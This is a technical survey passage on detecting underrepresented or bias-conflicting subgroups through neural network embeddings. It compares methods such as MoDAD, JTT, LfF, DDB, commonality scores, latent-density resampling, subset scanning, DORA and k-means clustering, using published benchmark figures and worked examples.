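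The cut-off mattered even more than the detector. When Pastore and colleagues used the SVM's own boundary instead of flagging the share α, accuracy on Corrupted CIFAR-10 was 37.88% at 95% correlation, 2 points below a network without debiasing. At 98% and 99.5% correlation, accuracy was 30.80% and 23.21%, slightly better than without debiasing.

The likely reason is the SVM's contamination parameter, which was set to 0.5. If this is the parameter ν in the one-class SVM, up to half of the images used to fit the boundary can fall outside it. In a class with 950 bias-aligned and 50 bias-conflicting images, the default rule might then flag about 475 bias-aligned images. Even if it also flagged all 50 bias-conflicting images, precision would be below 10%, and retraining would mostly repeat bias-aligned images.

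An SVM can therefore rank the images well and still be useless if the cut-off is wrong. MoDAD gets a workable cut-off without bias labels by counting the biased network's errors, so it is less purely an outlier detector than its title suggests. The number of images it flags also depends on how difficult the task is. If blurred photographs or wrong labels cause many errors, MoDAD flags more images, whether or not more of them break the bias.

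### Where the assumptions may fail

MoDAD needs class labels to train the biased network, separate the classes and count the errors. Auditors usually have these labels for a classifier, but not for an unlabelled photo collection. They also need the training data and enough computing power to train another network. The samples MoDAD flags are outliers in that network. The classifier under audit may have learned something different, so auditors still have to check its accuracy on the flagged group.

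In every dataset with known bias labels, between 95% and 99.5% of the training images follow one bias. *Towards Real-world Debiasing* (2024) criticises such benchmarks for building in correlations that are usually above 95%, and found that biases are distributed differently in real collections such as CelebA and the everyday photographs of COCO. If 70% of the old faces in a dataset were men, old women would make up 30% of their class. The biased network would probably classify many of them correctly. The SVM would then treat those women as part of the majority, and few of the old women would be outliers.

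A detector also can't flag bias-conflicting samples if the training set has none, and the missing group may be the one that most needs an audit. *BiasEdit* (2026) tested existing debiasing methods on training sets in which every image followed the bias. The methods were very accurate on bias-aligned test images but often worse than random guessing on bias-conflicting ones. BiasEdit instead detects attributes that might cause a bias and edits the images to create the missing combinations, which improved accuracy considerably.

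MoDAD also cannot report that a dataset is unbiased. If the network makes any errors in a class, the method flags half as many images as there are errors, and the developer retrains on them. On the original, uncorrupted CIFAR-10, this reduced accuracy from 84.98% to 82.87%, a small loss compared with the gains on biased data.

A dataset can also contain several biases at once. *Bias In, Bias Out?* (De Moura Matos, Sad Saoud and colleagues, 2026) reports results for digits whose left and right background colours both correlate with the digit. An ordinary network was correct 30.3% of the time when only the left colour broke the pattern, and 97.2% when only the right colour did. With Learning from Failure (LfF), Nam and colleagues' debiasing method, these figures became 98.6% and 4.7%, because the method had replaced reliance on the left colour with reliance on the right. MoDAD wasn't part of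 this comparison, but it also depends on a network that has learned one dominant bias, so it could have the same difficulty.

### Errors, losses and clusters

Several other methods are designed to find the same samples without bias labels for the training data, and comparing against them shows whether outlier scores add anything. Just Train Twice (JTT) trains an ordinary network for a few epochs and flags the training samples that this network gets wrong as bias-conflicting. It then trains a second network on data in which the flagged samples are repeated. JTT still uses a validation set with bias labels to choose when to stop training the first network and how many times to repeat the flagged samples.

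LfF doesn't divide the samples into two sets. It trains a biased network with GCE and a second network with the ordinary loss at the same time, and weights each sample x in the second network's training by

W(x) = loss of the biased network / (loss of the biased network + loss of the second network).

If the biased network has a loss of 4.0 on an old woman's face and the second network has a loss of 0.5, the weight is 0.89. If the losses on an old man's face are 0.01 and 0.5, the weight is 0.02. The weights change during training, so a sample's influence falls as the biased network memorises it.

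GEORGE clusters the embeddings within each class and treats every cluster as a possible subgroup. Like other clustering methods, it can miss minorities that are too small or scattered to form their own clusters.

Ciranni, Pastore and colleagues (2025), in *Diffusing DeBias*, compared these methods with MoDAD and with a new one of their own, DDB. They report worst-group accuracy for Waterbirds and accuracy on bias-conflicting faces for BFFHQ:

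| Method | How it finds the samples | Waterbirds | BFFHQ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | – | 62.6% | 60.1% |
| GEORGE | Clusters of embeddings | 76.2% | – |
| LfF | Loss of a biased network | 78.0% | 63.0% |
| JTT | Errors of a briefly trained network | 83.8% | 62.2% |
| MoDAD | Outlying embeddings in a biased network | 89.4% | 68.3% |
| DDB, two-step version | Errors of a network trained on synthetic images | 90.8% | 74.7% |

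The Waterbirds figure for MoDAD may not be comparable with the others. The original MoDAD paper reports that figure, 89.43%, as the average accuracy on all bias-conflicting images, and the accuracy of the worst group could be lower. With ordinary training, the average accuracy on these images is 84.3%, while the worst-group accuracy is 62.6%.

On Corrupted CIFAR-10, MoDAD had no clear advantage over LfF. Pastore and colleagues list 50.7% for LfF and 50.5% for MoDAD at 95% correlation, and 28.8% and 27.3% at 99.5%. The evidence favouring outlier scores therefore comes from the photographs of birds, faces and actions.

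Final accuracy also depends on how each method retrains the network, so Pastore and colleagues tested the choice of samples separately by keeping MoDAD's retraining but using the samples that JTT flags. Accuracy on bias-conflicting images fell from 89.4% to 87.9% on Waterbirds and from 68.3% to 61.1% on BFFHQ, only 1 point above ordinary training. On BAR, overall accuracy fell from 69.8% to 63.3%. This is good evidence that MoDAD chooses better samples than JTT, but the outlier detector may not be the reason, because JTT takes its errors from an ordinary network and MoDAD uses one trained with GCE.

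DDB suggests that a biased network's errors can identify bias-conflicting samples very well if the network is good enough. Ciranni and colleagues first train a diffusion model, which generates images, on each class of the biased data. Its pictures mostly follow the bias. They then train the biased network only on 1,000 such pictures per class, so it can't memorise any real bias-conflicting samples. They run this network on the real training images and flag those it misclassifies with a loss more than three standard deviations above the average. They mention anomaly detection as another way to choose the samples, but prefer this simpler rule.

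The method takes a lot of computation, since training the diffusion model on BFFHQ took about 14 hours on a data-centre graphics processor. But it slightly raised accuracy even on the original, unbiased CIFAR-10, from 83.3% to 84.2%.

Ciranni and colleagues also tried flagging every image that the biased network misclassified. They report that this separated bias-aligned from bias-conflicting samples with 96% accuracy on BFFHQ. If that is ordinary accuracy, it means 768 mistakes among 19,200 faces. Even if the method found all 96 bias-conflicting faces, its precision would be only 11% and its F1 0.20, far below MoDAD's F1 of 0.75.

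Yet this imprecise set of flags led to a final accuracy of 71.4% on bias-conflicting faces, higher than MoDAD's 68.3%. DDB retrains with a different algorithm, group DRO, which gives more weight to whichever group the network currently handles worst, so the two figures don't isolate the effect of the flags. But they show that a method can improve a classifier without identifying the minority precisely. An auditor who wants to identify the minority should therefore compare methods by precision and recall, and choose MoDAD over the plain error set even though the error set led to a more accurate classifier.

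De Moura Matos and colleagues, who include MoDAD's first author, also don't use outlier scores. They debias a network by switching off some of its units, without changing the remaining weights. When they have no bias labels, they train a second network for one epoch and use its predictions instead. For hair colour in CelebA, where gender is the spurious feature, this raised accuracy on unbiased test data from 76.5% to 87.5%.

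### Errors predicted from each layer

MoDAD examines only the last hidden layer, but a bias may be easier to detect in another layer. *MABR* (Yin, Wang and Ling, 2025) attaches a small classifier to every layer of a language model. Each classifier receives its layer's embedding of a text, without the correct label, and predicts whether the main model will classify the text correctly. If a classifier confidently predicts success, Yin and colleagues assume that the text contains a simple feature the model uses as a shortcut. They expect early layers to reveal associations with single words, such as "nurse" with women, and later layers to reveal subtler stereotypes.

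This mostly selects easy texts that follow a bias, so they also add the texts the main model misclassifies. They then train the model so that another classifier at each layer can't distinguish the selected texts from the rest. In tests on 100,000 tweets and 400,000 online biographies, this reduced differences related to race and gender, sometimes by more than methods that use demographic labels.

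These tests concern traits that discrimination law protects, unlike the image benchmarks with backgrounds or corruptions. But the method is less useful for finding an unknown group, because the texts it selects include both those that follow a bias and those that may break it, so an auditor couldn't treat them as a minority.

### Finding the feature instead of the samples

*Bias Leaves a Gradient Trail* (Vitry, Edgeworth and colleagues, 2026) uses gradient probes to look for the spurious feature itself. The probes work on the classifier under audit, without retraining it or using its training data. The auditor needs only a separate set of class-labelled images, including some that the classifier gets wrong.

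The method first takes the images the network assigns to a class, cuts them into patches, and collects each patch's activations in the last hidden layer. It then approximates each patch's activations as a weighted sum of a few recurring patterns, called concepts, with no negative weights. On Waterbirds, Vitry and colleagues used ten concepts per class. One concept might respond to the shape of a bird and another to the sea.

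For each misclassified image, they then change the activations a by one step that reduces the loss L:

a′ = a − d × (gradient of L with respect to a)

where d is the size of the step. If the classifier mistakes a waterbird on land for a landbird, the step tends to add the sea concept, because the classifier relies on the sea to recognise waterbirds. If it mistakes a landbird at sea for a waterbird, the step tends to remove that concept. Concepts for the bird itself should change less, since a misclassified waterbird already has a waterbird's shape.

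A concept's bias score averages two net shares: how often the step activates the concept in missed members of the class, and how often it removes the concept from images wrongly assigned to the class. If these shares were 70% and 60% for the sea concept, its score would be 0.65. Vitry and colleagues treat concepts that score above 0.55 as biased.

On Waterbirds, the activity of these concepts had an average absolute correlation of 0.39 with the type of background, compared with 0.15 for other pairs of concepts and biases. Suppressing the highest-scoring concepts raised worst-group accuracy by up to 17.9 points. On CelebA, where the task was to recognise blond hair and the spurious feature was gender, the improvement was up to 10.4 points. But the correlations with gender were weak, at 0.16 for the flagged concepts and 0.12 for the others, and none exceeded 0.4. The flagged concepts affected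 the classifier's decisions, but an auditor who looked at them might not have recognised gender as the problem.

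## Scoring rarity by neuron firing patterns, latent density and subset scanning

LOF, isolation forest and the other standard detectors treat an embedding as a point and measure how isolated it is. Some researchers instead measure rarity unit by unit. They count how often each unit fires, estimate how common its value is, or look for a set of units that have unusual values in the same images.

### The commonality score

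Paterson, Calinescu and Picardi (2019), in *Detection and Mitigation of Rare Subclasses in Deep Neural Network Classifiers*, looked for underrepresented kinds of case within a class that is otherwise well represented. Their commonality score needs a trained classifier, its labelled training data and the images to score. It uses only whether each unit in the last hidden layer fires for an image, not how strongly the unit responds. In a ReLU layer, the natural definition of firing is an activation above zero.

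For each unit i and class j, the auditor first counts the training images of class j that make the unit fire. This count is cᵢⱼ. If the network assigns a new image x to class j, then

score(x) = Σᵢ aᵢ(x) cᵢⱼ / Σᵢ cᵢⱼ,

where aᵢ(x) is 1 if unit i fires for the image and 0 if it doesn't. A low score means that the image fails to activate many of the units that usually fire for its class.

Suppose a layer has four units, and they fire for 90, 80, 25 and 5 of the 100 smiling portraits in the training data. The counts add up to 200. Three new portraits that the network classifies as smiling would get these scores:

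| Portrait | Units that fire | Score |
|---|---|---|
| A | 1 and 2 | (90 + 80)/200 = 0.85 |
| B | 3 and 4 | (25 + 5)/200 = 0.15 |
| C | 1, 2 and 4 | (90 + 80 + 5)/200 = 0.875 |

Portrait B is clearly unusual. But portrait C scores higher than A, even though unit 4 fires for only 5% of smiles. An additional firing unit can only raise the score, so the formula detects when common features are missing, but not when rare ones are present. If a portrait of someone in swimming goggles activated all the usual units plus a goggles unit, it would score as especially common. The score is better suited to groups that activate the layer weakly, as the underrepresented faces did in *InsideBias*.

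Masking is less of a problem than with LOF, because the score doesn't depend on an image's neighbours. If 50 of 1,000 smiling portraits activate units that fire for none of the others, each of those units has a count of only 50. The 50 portraits therefore get low scores however close together they are.

A more serious weakness is that the score uses the class the network predicts. If the network mistakes a husky on snow for a wolf, the formula compares the husky with wolves. The units that respond to snow fire for most wolves, so the husky could get a high score. An auditor with the correct labels could avoid this by using the counts for the correct class.

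To turn scores into flags, Paterson and colleagues use Tukey's fences, a rule based on quartiles. If Q₁ is the score that a quarter of the images fall below and Q₃ the score that three quarters fall below, the cut-off is

τ = Q₁ − 1.5 × (Q₃ − Q₁).

With quartiles of 0.70 and 0.80, for example, the rule flags every image that scores below 0.55. Unlike a rule that always flags the top 5%, it may flag none. It would flag about 0.35% of images if the scores followed a normal distribution.

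### Digits, cats and dogs

Paterson and colleagues tested the score on MNIST, a collection of handwritten digits, and on photographs of cats and dogs. On both datasets, the rule flagged about ten times as many images as it would have if the scores were normally distributed, so the scores had a long lower tail.

| | MNIST | Cats and dogs |
|---|---|---|
| Test images | 10,000 | 4,989 |
| Flagged | 356 | 190 |
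| Error rate among the flagged | 11.2% | 20.5% |
| Error rate overall | 0.87% | 10.5% |

On MNIST, 40 of the 356 flagged digits were misclassified. The network made 87 errors in total, so the flagged 3.6% of images contained almost half of them. The result for cats and dogs is much weaker. An error rate of 20.5% means that 39 of the 190 flagged images were misclassified, about 7% of the network's 526 errors. The paper is inconsistent about this rate, since a later breakdown lists only 33 errors, which would be 17.4%.

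In a further test, 247 of 6,934 new photographs of cats and dogs scored below the cut-off. The network had misclassified 42 of the 247, while Paterson and colleagues would have expected 26 errors in a random sample of that size.

They also tested whether people could recognise a group from the scores. Twenty volunteers in nine teams compared the 25 lowest-scoring and 25 highest-scoring test images of a class, and listed features that appeared only in the low-scoring set. Eight teams noticed that the low-scoring fours had a closed, triangular top. Six noticed a horizontal bar through the low-scoring sevens, and six noticed that the low-scoring cats were light in colour.

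These features were rare in the training data. Only 6% of the fours were triangular and 13% of the sevens had a bar. Light-coloured cats made up about 9% of the cats, an estimate based on 30 random samples of 25 pictures. This is good evidence that people can use a hidden layer to find a subgroup that nobody had labelled. However, the researchers helped the volunteers by telling them that the low-scoring images showed something underrepresented. Two teams also noticed that the backgrounds were light, so the colour of the cats may not have been the only cause of the low scores.

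Paterson and colleagues found no such pattern in 25 randomly chosen misclassified cats. They made this comparison themselves instead of giving it to the nine teams, so it is weaker evidence that an auditor needs the score and couldn't just inspect the errors.

The score found the light-coloured cats, which were rare, but it's less clear that the network classified them badly. According to the later breakdown, the network misclassified 19 of the 144 flagged cats (13%, only slightly above the overall error rate) and 14 of the 46 flagged dogs (30%). After the researchers added 705 pictures of light-coloured cats to the training data and trained a new network, the number of flagged images fell from 190 to 10. But misclassified cats fell only from 224 to 222, while misclassified dogs fell from 302 to 262.

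### Latent density in a face detector

The commonality score depends on features that a classifier learned for its own task, and these features may leave out the trait that defines a group. *Uncovering and Mitigating Algorithmic Bias through Learned Latent Structure* (Amini, Soleimany and colleagues, 2019) addressed this by training a network both to decide whether a picture contains a face and to compress each face into a short list of numbers from which a second network can reconstruct the picture. A good reconstruction requires these numbers to capture features such as skin tone and hair, even if those features don't help to tell faces from other objects.

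The network is a variational autoencoder with an added classification output. For each face, its first half, the encoder, produces a mean μ and a standard deviation σ for each of k latent variables. It draws a value z = μ + σε for each variable, where ε is random noise from a standard normal distribution, and passes these values to the second half, the decoder. The training loss is a weighted sum of three terms:

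- the classification error;
- the difference between the original picture and its reconstruction;
- a penalty that keeps the latent variables close to a standard normal distribution.

For pictures without a face, the network learns only from the classification error, because the researchers wanted to rebalance only the faces.

At the start of every pass through the training data, Amini and colleagues compute the latent variables of all the faces and make a histogram of each variable. The probability of drawing face x for training is then proportional to

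W(x) = Π over i of 1/(Qᵢ(zᵢ(x)) + α),

where Qᵢ(zᵢ(x)) is the share of faces in the same histogram bin as x for variable i. A face with rare values therefore appears more often in training. The constant α controls the strength of the effect, which disappears as α becomes very large.

Suppose there are two latent variables. One face falls into a bin holding 20% of the faces on each variable, while a second face falls into a 20% bin on one and a 1% bin on the other. With α = 0.01, the second face appears in training 0.21/0.02 = 10.5 times as often as the first. With α = 0.1, the ratio is only 0.30/0.11, or about 2.7.

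Separate histograms avoid the difficulty of estimating density in many dimensions, but they can't detect rare combinations of common values. Among the faces in BFFHQ, for example, old women are rare, although women and old people are both common. If one latent variable encoded age and another encoded gender, an old woman would get no extra weight.

Amini and colleagues trained the detector on 200,000 faces from CelebA and 200,000 pictures of other things. The ten faces with the lowest sampling probabilities had similar skin tone, hair colour and background, and a forward gaze. The ten with the highest included faces with hats, glasses, tilted heads, shadows and darker skin. Darker skin was therefore one of several features that made a face count as rare. The paper doesn't report what share of the heavily weighted faces had darker skin, so these examples don't provide a flag rate.

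The researchers did measure the effect on different groups of people, using 1,270 portraits of African and European parliamentarians. They divided these into four groups by skin tone (darker or lighter) and gender, and measured bias as the variance of the four accuracies. Its square root, the standard deviation, is easier to interpret:

| Resampling | Average accuracy | Variance between groups | Standard deviation |
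|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95.13% | 28.84 | 5.4 points |
| α = 0.1 | 95.84% | 25.43 | 5.0 points |
| α = 0.05 | 96.47% | 18.08 | 4.3 points |
| α = 0.01 | 97.13% | 9.49 | 3.1 points |
| α = 0.001 | 97.36% | 9.43 | 3.1 points |

Accuracy rose significantly for men with darker skin and hardly changed for men with lighter skin, for whom it was already highest. Amini and colleagues attribute the remaining gap to the small number of darker-skinned men in the training data, since sampling the same faces more often doesn't add new ones.

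The resampling probably caused most of the gain, because the improvement grew as α fell among networks that all had a decoder. Some of the gain could also have come from learning to reconstruct faces, since the network without resampling had no decoder. More seriously, every test picture contained a face, so a detector that had become more likely to report a face in any picture would also have scored better.

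### Deep subset scanning

The scores of Paterson and Amini rate each image separately, whereas deep subset scanning can search for a group of images and a group of units at the same time. It needs a trained network, a reference set of ordinary inputs and a test set that may contain unusual ones. Rateike, Cintas and colleagues (2023) explain the method for language models in *Weakly Supervised Detection of Hallucinations in LLM Activations*, but the steps are the same for portraits.

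The scan first converts every activation in the test set into a p-value, which describes how often the reference set produces an activation at least as high. For test input m and unit j, with B reference inputs,

p = (1 + number of reference inputs whose activation on unit j is at least as high) / (1 + B).

If 4 of 999 reference portraits activate a unit at least as strongly as a test portrait does, the test portrait's p-value for that unit is (4 + 1)/(999 + 1), or 0.005. To find unusually low activations, the scan instead counts the reference portraits whose activations are at least as low. The p-values depend only on ranks, so differences in scale between units don't affect them. Many activations in a ReLU layer are exactly zero, which produces ties. Rateike and colleagues handle ties by drawing a random value between the lowest and highest p-value that the tied positions allow.

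The p-values form a table with one row per input and one column per unit. If the test set contains nothing unusual, about 5% of the values in each column should be below 0.05. The scan looks for a set of rows and columns where the share is much higher. To measure the excess for N p-values, of which N_α are below a threshold α, Rateike and colleagues use a statistic called Higher Criticism:

F = |N_α − αN| / √(Nα(1 − α))

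F is the difference between the actual and expected number of small p-values, divided by the standard deviation expected by chance. The scan tries several values of α and keeps the highest F.

A joint search can find a group whose members hardly stand out individually. Suppose a layer has 512 units that vary independently, and ten of them respond unusually strongly to every member of a group of 20. An ordinary portrait has about 26 p-values below α = 0.05 by chance, and a group member has about 35. A few per cent of ordinary portraits also reach 35, so a test set of 1,000 would contain more of these portraits than group members.

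A scan of one portrait can select exactly the units with small p-values, which gives an F of about 22 for the typical ordinary portrait and about 26 for the typical member. A joint scan can select all 20 members and the ten units they share. All 200 p-values in this block are small, so F is about 62. One portrait can easily have 35 unusual units by chance, but it is very unlikely that the same ten units would be unusual in the same 20 portraits by chance.

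Checking every possible block is impossible, since 1,000 portraits alone have 2¹⁰⁰⁰ subsets. But for a fixed set of units and a fixed α, the best set of portraits always consists of those with the largest shares of small p-values. The scan can therefore rank the portraits by this share and check only the top one, the top two and so on, which takes 1,000 checks. In *Pattern Detection in the Activation Space for Identifying Synthesized Content* (2021), the search then fixes the portraits and chooses units in the same way, alternating between the two until the score stops rising. The result may be only a local maximum, so the search restarts from several random positions. *Towards Creativity Characterization of Generative Models via Group-based Subset Scanning* (2022) uses the same kind of joint search to characterise the output of generative models.

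Rateike and colleagues tested the scan on 800 statements about cities, 10% of which were false, such as "Surrey is a city in Kenya." The reference set contained only true statements. They scanned two language models, BERT and the larger OPT, and compared the results with a classifier trained on labelled true and false statements about other topics.

| Model and layer | Method | Precision | Recall |
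|---|---|---|---|
| BERT, layer 12 | Scan for high and low activations | 6.5% | 46.5% |
| BERT, layer 12 | Trained classifier | 12.8% | 42.8% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Scan for high and low activations | 45.0% | 60.5% |
| OPT, layer 20 | Trained classifier | 33.0% | 74.2% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Scan for high and low activations | 69.3% | 41.8% |
| OPT, layer 24 | Trained classifier | 27.4% | 75.2% |

Flagging statements at random would give a precision of 10%, so the scan found nothing useful in BERT. In OPT it did about as well as the trained classifier, with higher precision and lower recall, although it used no labelled false statements. The results for layer 24 varied a lot between test samples, with a standard deviation of 27 points for precision.

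Rateike and colleagues point out that the scan can detect anomalies but can't show their absence. The poor result for BERT could mean that the model doesn't represent falsehood in that layer or that the scan is too weak to detect it. They compared the scan with a trained classifier partly to tell these explanations apart.

The reference set is a greater obstacle for an auditor looking for an unknown minority. It should contain only ordinary cases, but the auditor cannot remove the minority without knowing who belongs to it. If the auditor uses the whole training set, the minority's members raise each other's p-values. A group that makes up 5% of the reference set and has the highest activations on some unit would have p-values spread between 0 and 0.05 on that unit, which are still small. A group that makes up 30% would have p-values up to 0.30, and most of its members would look ordinary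 at α = 0.05. The scan can therefore tolerate some contamination if the group is rare.

### Skin images and skin tone

Kim, Tadesse and colleagues (2021), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection in Dermatology using Input Perturbation and Subset Scanning*, applied subset scanning to images of people and reported the results by skin tone. They trained a skin disease classifier on ISIC 2019, a collection of close-up images taken with a dermatoscope. They then tried to detect unfamiliar images, which were either pictures of two diseases left out of training or pictures from SD-198, most of which came from ordinary cameras and phones. They scanned each image separately for its most unusual set of units, so they didn't search jointly for a group of images.

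Scanning all eight chosen layers detected the SD-198 pictures with an AUROC of 0.91, compared with 0.74 for a simple score based on the classifier's confidence. But this result required a small change to every image before the scan. Without that change, scans of individual layers reached at most 0.68. Kim and colleagues chose the size of the change by measuring its effect on images already known to be unfamiliar, and an auditor might not have such images.

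Hidden layers were little help in detecting the unfamiliar diseases. The classifier's confidence gave AUROCs of 0.81 and 0.73 for the two diseases, and a scan of the output layer came close. The scan of all eight layers, with the altered images, gave 0.48 and 0.40, which is worse than chance. The pictures of these diseases came from the same collection as the training data, so they differed from it much less than phone photographs did.

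Kim and colleagues estimated each person's skin tone from the colour of the healthy skin in the image and sorted the unfamiliar images into light, intermediate and dark. They tested six detection methods on three sets of unfamiliar images, and detection was best for dark images in 13 of the 18 comparisons. They suggest that this may be because the training data contained so few dark images, but also mention that diseases can look different on dark skin.

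Ten of those 13 comparisons came from the tests with unfamiliar diseases, which included only ten dark images of one disease and nine of the other. With ten dark images and an AUROC of about 0.8, the standard error is roughly 0.08, so large differences can easily arise by chance. SD-198 had 326 dark images, and the dark group came first in only three of its six comparisons. The AUROCs for light and dark images never differed by much more than 0.04. With the best method, they were 0.89 for light images and 0.92 for dark ones.

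The skin-tone estimates are also doubtful. *CAMEO* (2026) used the same colour measure on HAM10000, one of the collections that make up ISIC 2019, and abandoned it after a manual check. The images labelled dark were dark because of shadows, hair or the lesions, not because the patients had dark skin. *Revisiting Skin Tone Fairness in Dermatological Lesion Classification* (2023) found that different ways of computing the measure give different estimates, and that the choice of method can change the result of a fairness analysis of the same model.

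An auditor would also want to know whether the scan flags familiar diseases more often on dark skin than on light skin. Kim and colleagues' results don't show this, because they divided only the unfamiliar images by skin tone.

### Images that activate a class unit only moderately

Researchers usually study what a unit responds to by looking at the images that activate it most. O'Mahony, Nikolov and O'Sullivan (2024), in *Towards Utilising a Range of Neural Activations for Comprehending Representational Associations*, found that this can hide a spurious correlation. They trained a network to recognise shapes in pictures where squares were usually on the left. The six pictures that activated the "square" unit most contained large squares in various positions, so they did not reveal the bias. Pictures with activations near zero were more informative. Three of the six they sampled showed other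 shapes on the left, and some of the others showed squares that weren't on the left.

These activations are the network's class scores, so they come from its output, not a hidden layer. A score near zero usually means the prediction is uncertain. O'Mahony and colleagues use the scores to select images, then cluster them by their embeddings in the last hidden layer.

They tested this on hair colour in CelebA, where only 1,387 of 162,770 training images show blond men. For each of the two classes, "blond" and "non-blond", they took the 2,000 images with scores closest to zero. Some images appeared in both sets, so the combined selection had 3,839 images, or 2.4% of the data. It contained 1,137 of the network's 2,063 errors, or 55.1%. A classifier makes many of its errors where it is unsure, so this concentration alone doesn't show that the selected images form a meaningful group.

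Many of the images were also hard to label. The researchers used BLIP, a model that answers questions about pictures, to check whether each person was blond, and its answers contradicted the labels for 1,679 images. They removed these and sorted the remaining 2,160 into three clusters. After looking at 50 images from each, they described one cluster as oddly lit or otherwise unusual images and another as women with hair between blond and brown. The third contained many blond men, along with some blond women with short or tied-back hair. The hair in this cluster was clearly blond, so unclear hair colour does not explain the network's uncertainty.

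Clustering all of CelebA in the same layer didn't produce clusters that reflected the spurious correlation, because the majority obscured the blond men, but filtering first made them visible. When O'Mahony and colleagues adjusted the classifier's last layer using images from the suspicious clusters, worst-group accuracy rose from 47.8% to 85.5% on CelebA and from 68.4% to 87.8% on Waterbirds. GEORGE, which clusters without this filter, reached 53.7% and 76.2%, respectively.

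The method can miss minority members that the network confidently misclassifies, because their scores are far from zero. On CelebA, almost 45% of the errors lay outside the selection. A person must also inspect the clusters and decide which ones show an unacceptable weakness, although the number of images is manageable.

### Outlying units instead of outlying images

*DORA* (Bykov, Deb and colleagues, 2022) also runs outlier detectors inside a network, but it scores units rather than images. The goal is to find units that respond to something irrelevant to the task, such as a watermark. DORA doesn't need any data because it generates the images it uses.

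For each unit i, it creates a few synthetic images that activate the unit as strongly as possible. It then records how strongly every unit in the layer responds to those images, which gives a list of average activations rᵢ. The distance between units i and j is

d(i, j) = √((1 − cos(rᵢ, rⱼ))/2),

where cos is the cosine similarity of the two lists. Two units are close if the images made for them produce similar patterns of activation across the layer. LOF then looks for units that are far from their neighbours.

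LOF flagged six of the 512 units in a layer of the image classifier ResNet18. The synthetic images for one of them, unit 154, resembled Chinese characters. Bykov and colleagues tested it on photographs with and without added Chinese watermarks, and its activation separated the two with an AUROC of 0.94. The classifier had no category for watermarks, but it had learned to associate them with some of its categories, such as cartons.

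An outlying unit hasn't necessarily learned an unwanted feature. In a version of CLIP, the strongest of six outliers responded to white backgrounds, but the other five seemed to detect rare, natural things. DORA can also miss an unwanted feature that many units have learned, because those units may not be outliers.

To link an outlying unit to a group of people, an auditor would still have to run real portraits through the network and see which ones activate the unit. DORA describes units by the images that activate them most, and Bykov and colleagues acknowledge that this ignores images that activate them moderately. In the experiment with squares, the moderately activating images were the ones that revealed the bias.

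## Turning flagged samples into a named group and acting on it

An outlier detector gives the auditor a list of images without sorting them into groups. In the invented test set of 1,000 portraits, the detector flagged 80, and only 30 belonged to the group the auditor was looking for. The auditor still has to separate those 30 from the rest, work out what they have in common and decide what to do about them.

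Researchers have tried several ways of dividing cases into sets without group labels. The four below start from a whole dataset or class, but an auditor could also apply them to a list of flagged images.

### Clustering a hidden layer with k-means

An early example is *Hidden Stratification Causes Clinically Meaningful Failures in Machine Learning for Medical Imaging* (Oakden-Rayner, Carneiro and colleagues, 2019), which examined a network that detects pneumothorax, a collapsed lung, on chest X-rays. About 80% of the pneumothorax cases in the test set had already been treated with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. The patients without a drain are the ones whose lives may be at risk, but the network's AUROC was only 0.77 for their cases, compared with 0.94 for cases with a drain.

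A radiologist noticed this by looking through the network's errors. The researchers then checked whether k-means, a standard clustering algorithm, could have found the same group. It starts with k centres, assigns each image to the nearest one, moves each centre to the average of its images, and repeats until the assignments stop changing. This reduces the sum

Σᵢ ‖hᵢ − μ(i)‖²,

where hᵢ is the embedding of image i and μ(i) is the centre of its cluster.

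Oakden-Rayner and colleagues grouped the features just before the network's output into 2 to 5 clusters, one class at a time. For each number of clusters, they considered only clusters of more than 100 images and took the two whose error rates differed most. From these pairs, they kept the one whose centres were furthest apart. In the pneumothorax class, 84% of the images in the low-error cluster showed a drain, compared with 17% in the high-error cluster. Anyone comparing the two clusters would probably have noticed the difference.

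The same procedure failed on MURA, a collection of limb X-rays labelled normal or abnormal. The network was much worse at recognising degenerative joint disease (AUROC 0.76) than abnormalities in general (0.91), so there was a weak subgroup to find. But degenerative disease made up 12% of the high-error cluster and 8% of the low-error one, too small a difference to be much help in identifying the subgroup. Degenerative changes are subtler than a chest drain, and the layer may not have separated them. The minimum of 100 images also rules out small groups, such as the 50 portraits in the invented example.

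### A mixture model that includes the predictions

Bissoto, Hoang and colleagues (2025), in *Subgroup Performance Analysis in Hidden Stratifications*, adapted a method called DOMINO, which groups images by both their appearance and the classifier's predictions. For each image, zᵢ is its embedding, shortened with PCA, and ŷᵢ is the classifier's prediction. The method chooses subgroups Sⱼ to maximise

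Σᵢ log Σⱼ P(Sⱼ) × P(zᵢ | Sⱼ) × P(ŷᵢ | Sⱼ)^γ.

The first factor is the subgroup's share of the data. The second is high if the image looks like the subgroup's other members, and the third is high if the classifier's predictions for the image are similar to its predictions for those members. A larger γ gives more weight to the predictions. The original DOMINO also used the correct labels, but Bissoto and colleagues left them out so that the method could sort unlabelled images. An auditor still needs correct labels to measure accuracy in each subgroup. The embeddings come from CLIP, so the method doesn't use the classifier's own hidden layers.

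The researchers first added two artefacts to chest X-rays, bright vertical lines and a hospital tag, and linked both to the diagnosis. Comparing accuracy with and without the lines missed the much larger gap that the tag caused. The subgroups that the method found revealed this gap, although it had no labels for either artefact.

In the test on unaltered X-rays, where the task was to detect an enlarged heart, the method sorted the images into 15 subgroups. Accuracy was around 90% in most subgroups but below 60% in some. This gap is unlikely to be due to chance, because an average subgroup had about 1,500 test images, enough to measure accuracy to within a point or two. Splitting the patients by recorded attributes such as age or sex revealed no gap as large, and the subgroups matched sex, age and ethnicity poorly.

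The most dramatic result, a subgroup of skin lesions that the classifier got right only 5% of the time, is harder to interpret. The subgroup contained 721 benign and 17 malignant lesions, so the classifier must have called roughly 700 benign lesions malignant. With γ set to 50, the predictions strongly influence the grouping, and almost all lesions in the collection are benign. Any subgroup made up mainly of lesions that the classifier calls malignant would therefore have low accuracy, even if those lesions had nothing else in common. However, the subgroups the method found also matched visible features such as colour and size, so predictions were not the only influence.

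### Directions with a long tail

Dehghankar and Asudeh look for a direction along which most records lie close together and a few trail off to one side. They measure this with Pearson's median skewness:

skew = 3 × (mean − median) / standard deviation

In the one-unit layer, four majority portraits at 0, 1, 2 and 3 and one minority portrait at 10 have a skew of 0.91. Adding minority portraits at 11 and 12 raises the skew to 1.49, whereas the same addition gave the portrait at 10 an ordinary LOF score with k = 2. Masking is therefore less of a problem for skew than for LOF, provided the minority group remains clearly smaller than the majority.

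The number of possible directions is infinite, but with two features the researchers can search them systematically. With more features, they take the records the model predicts worst, draw lines from some of these to other records, and rank the lines by skew. They keep a direction only if the worst-predicted records in its tail meet the loss threshold τ. A person then examines those records.

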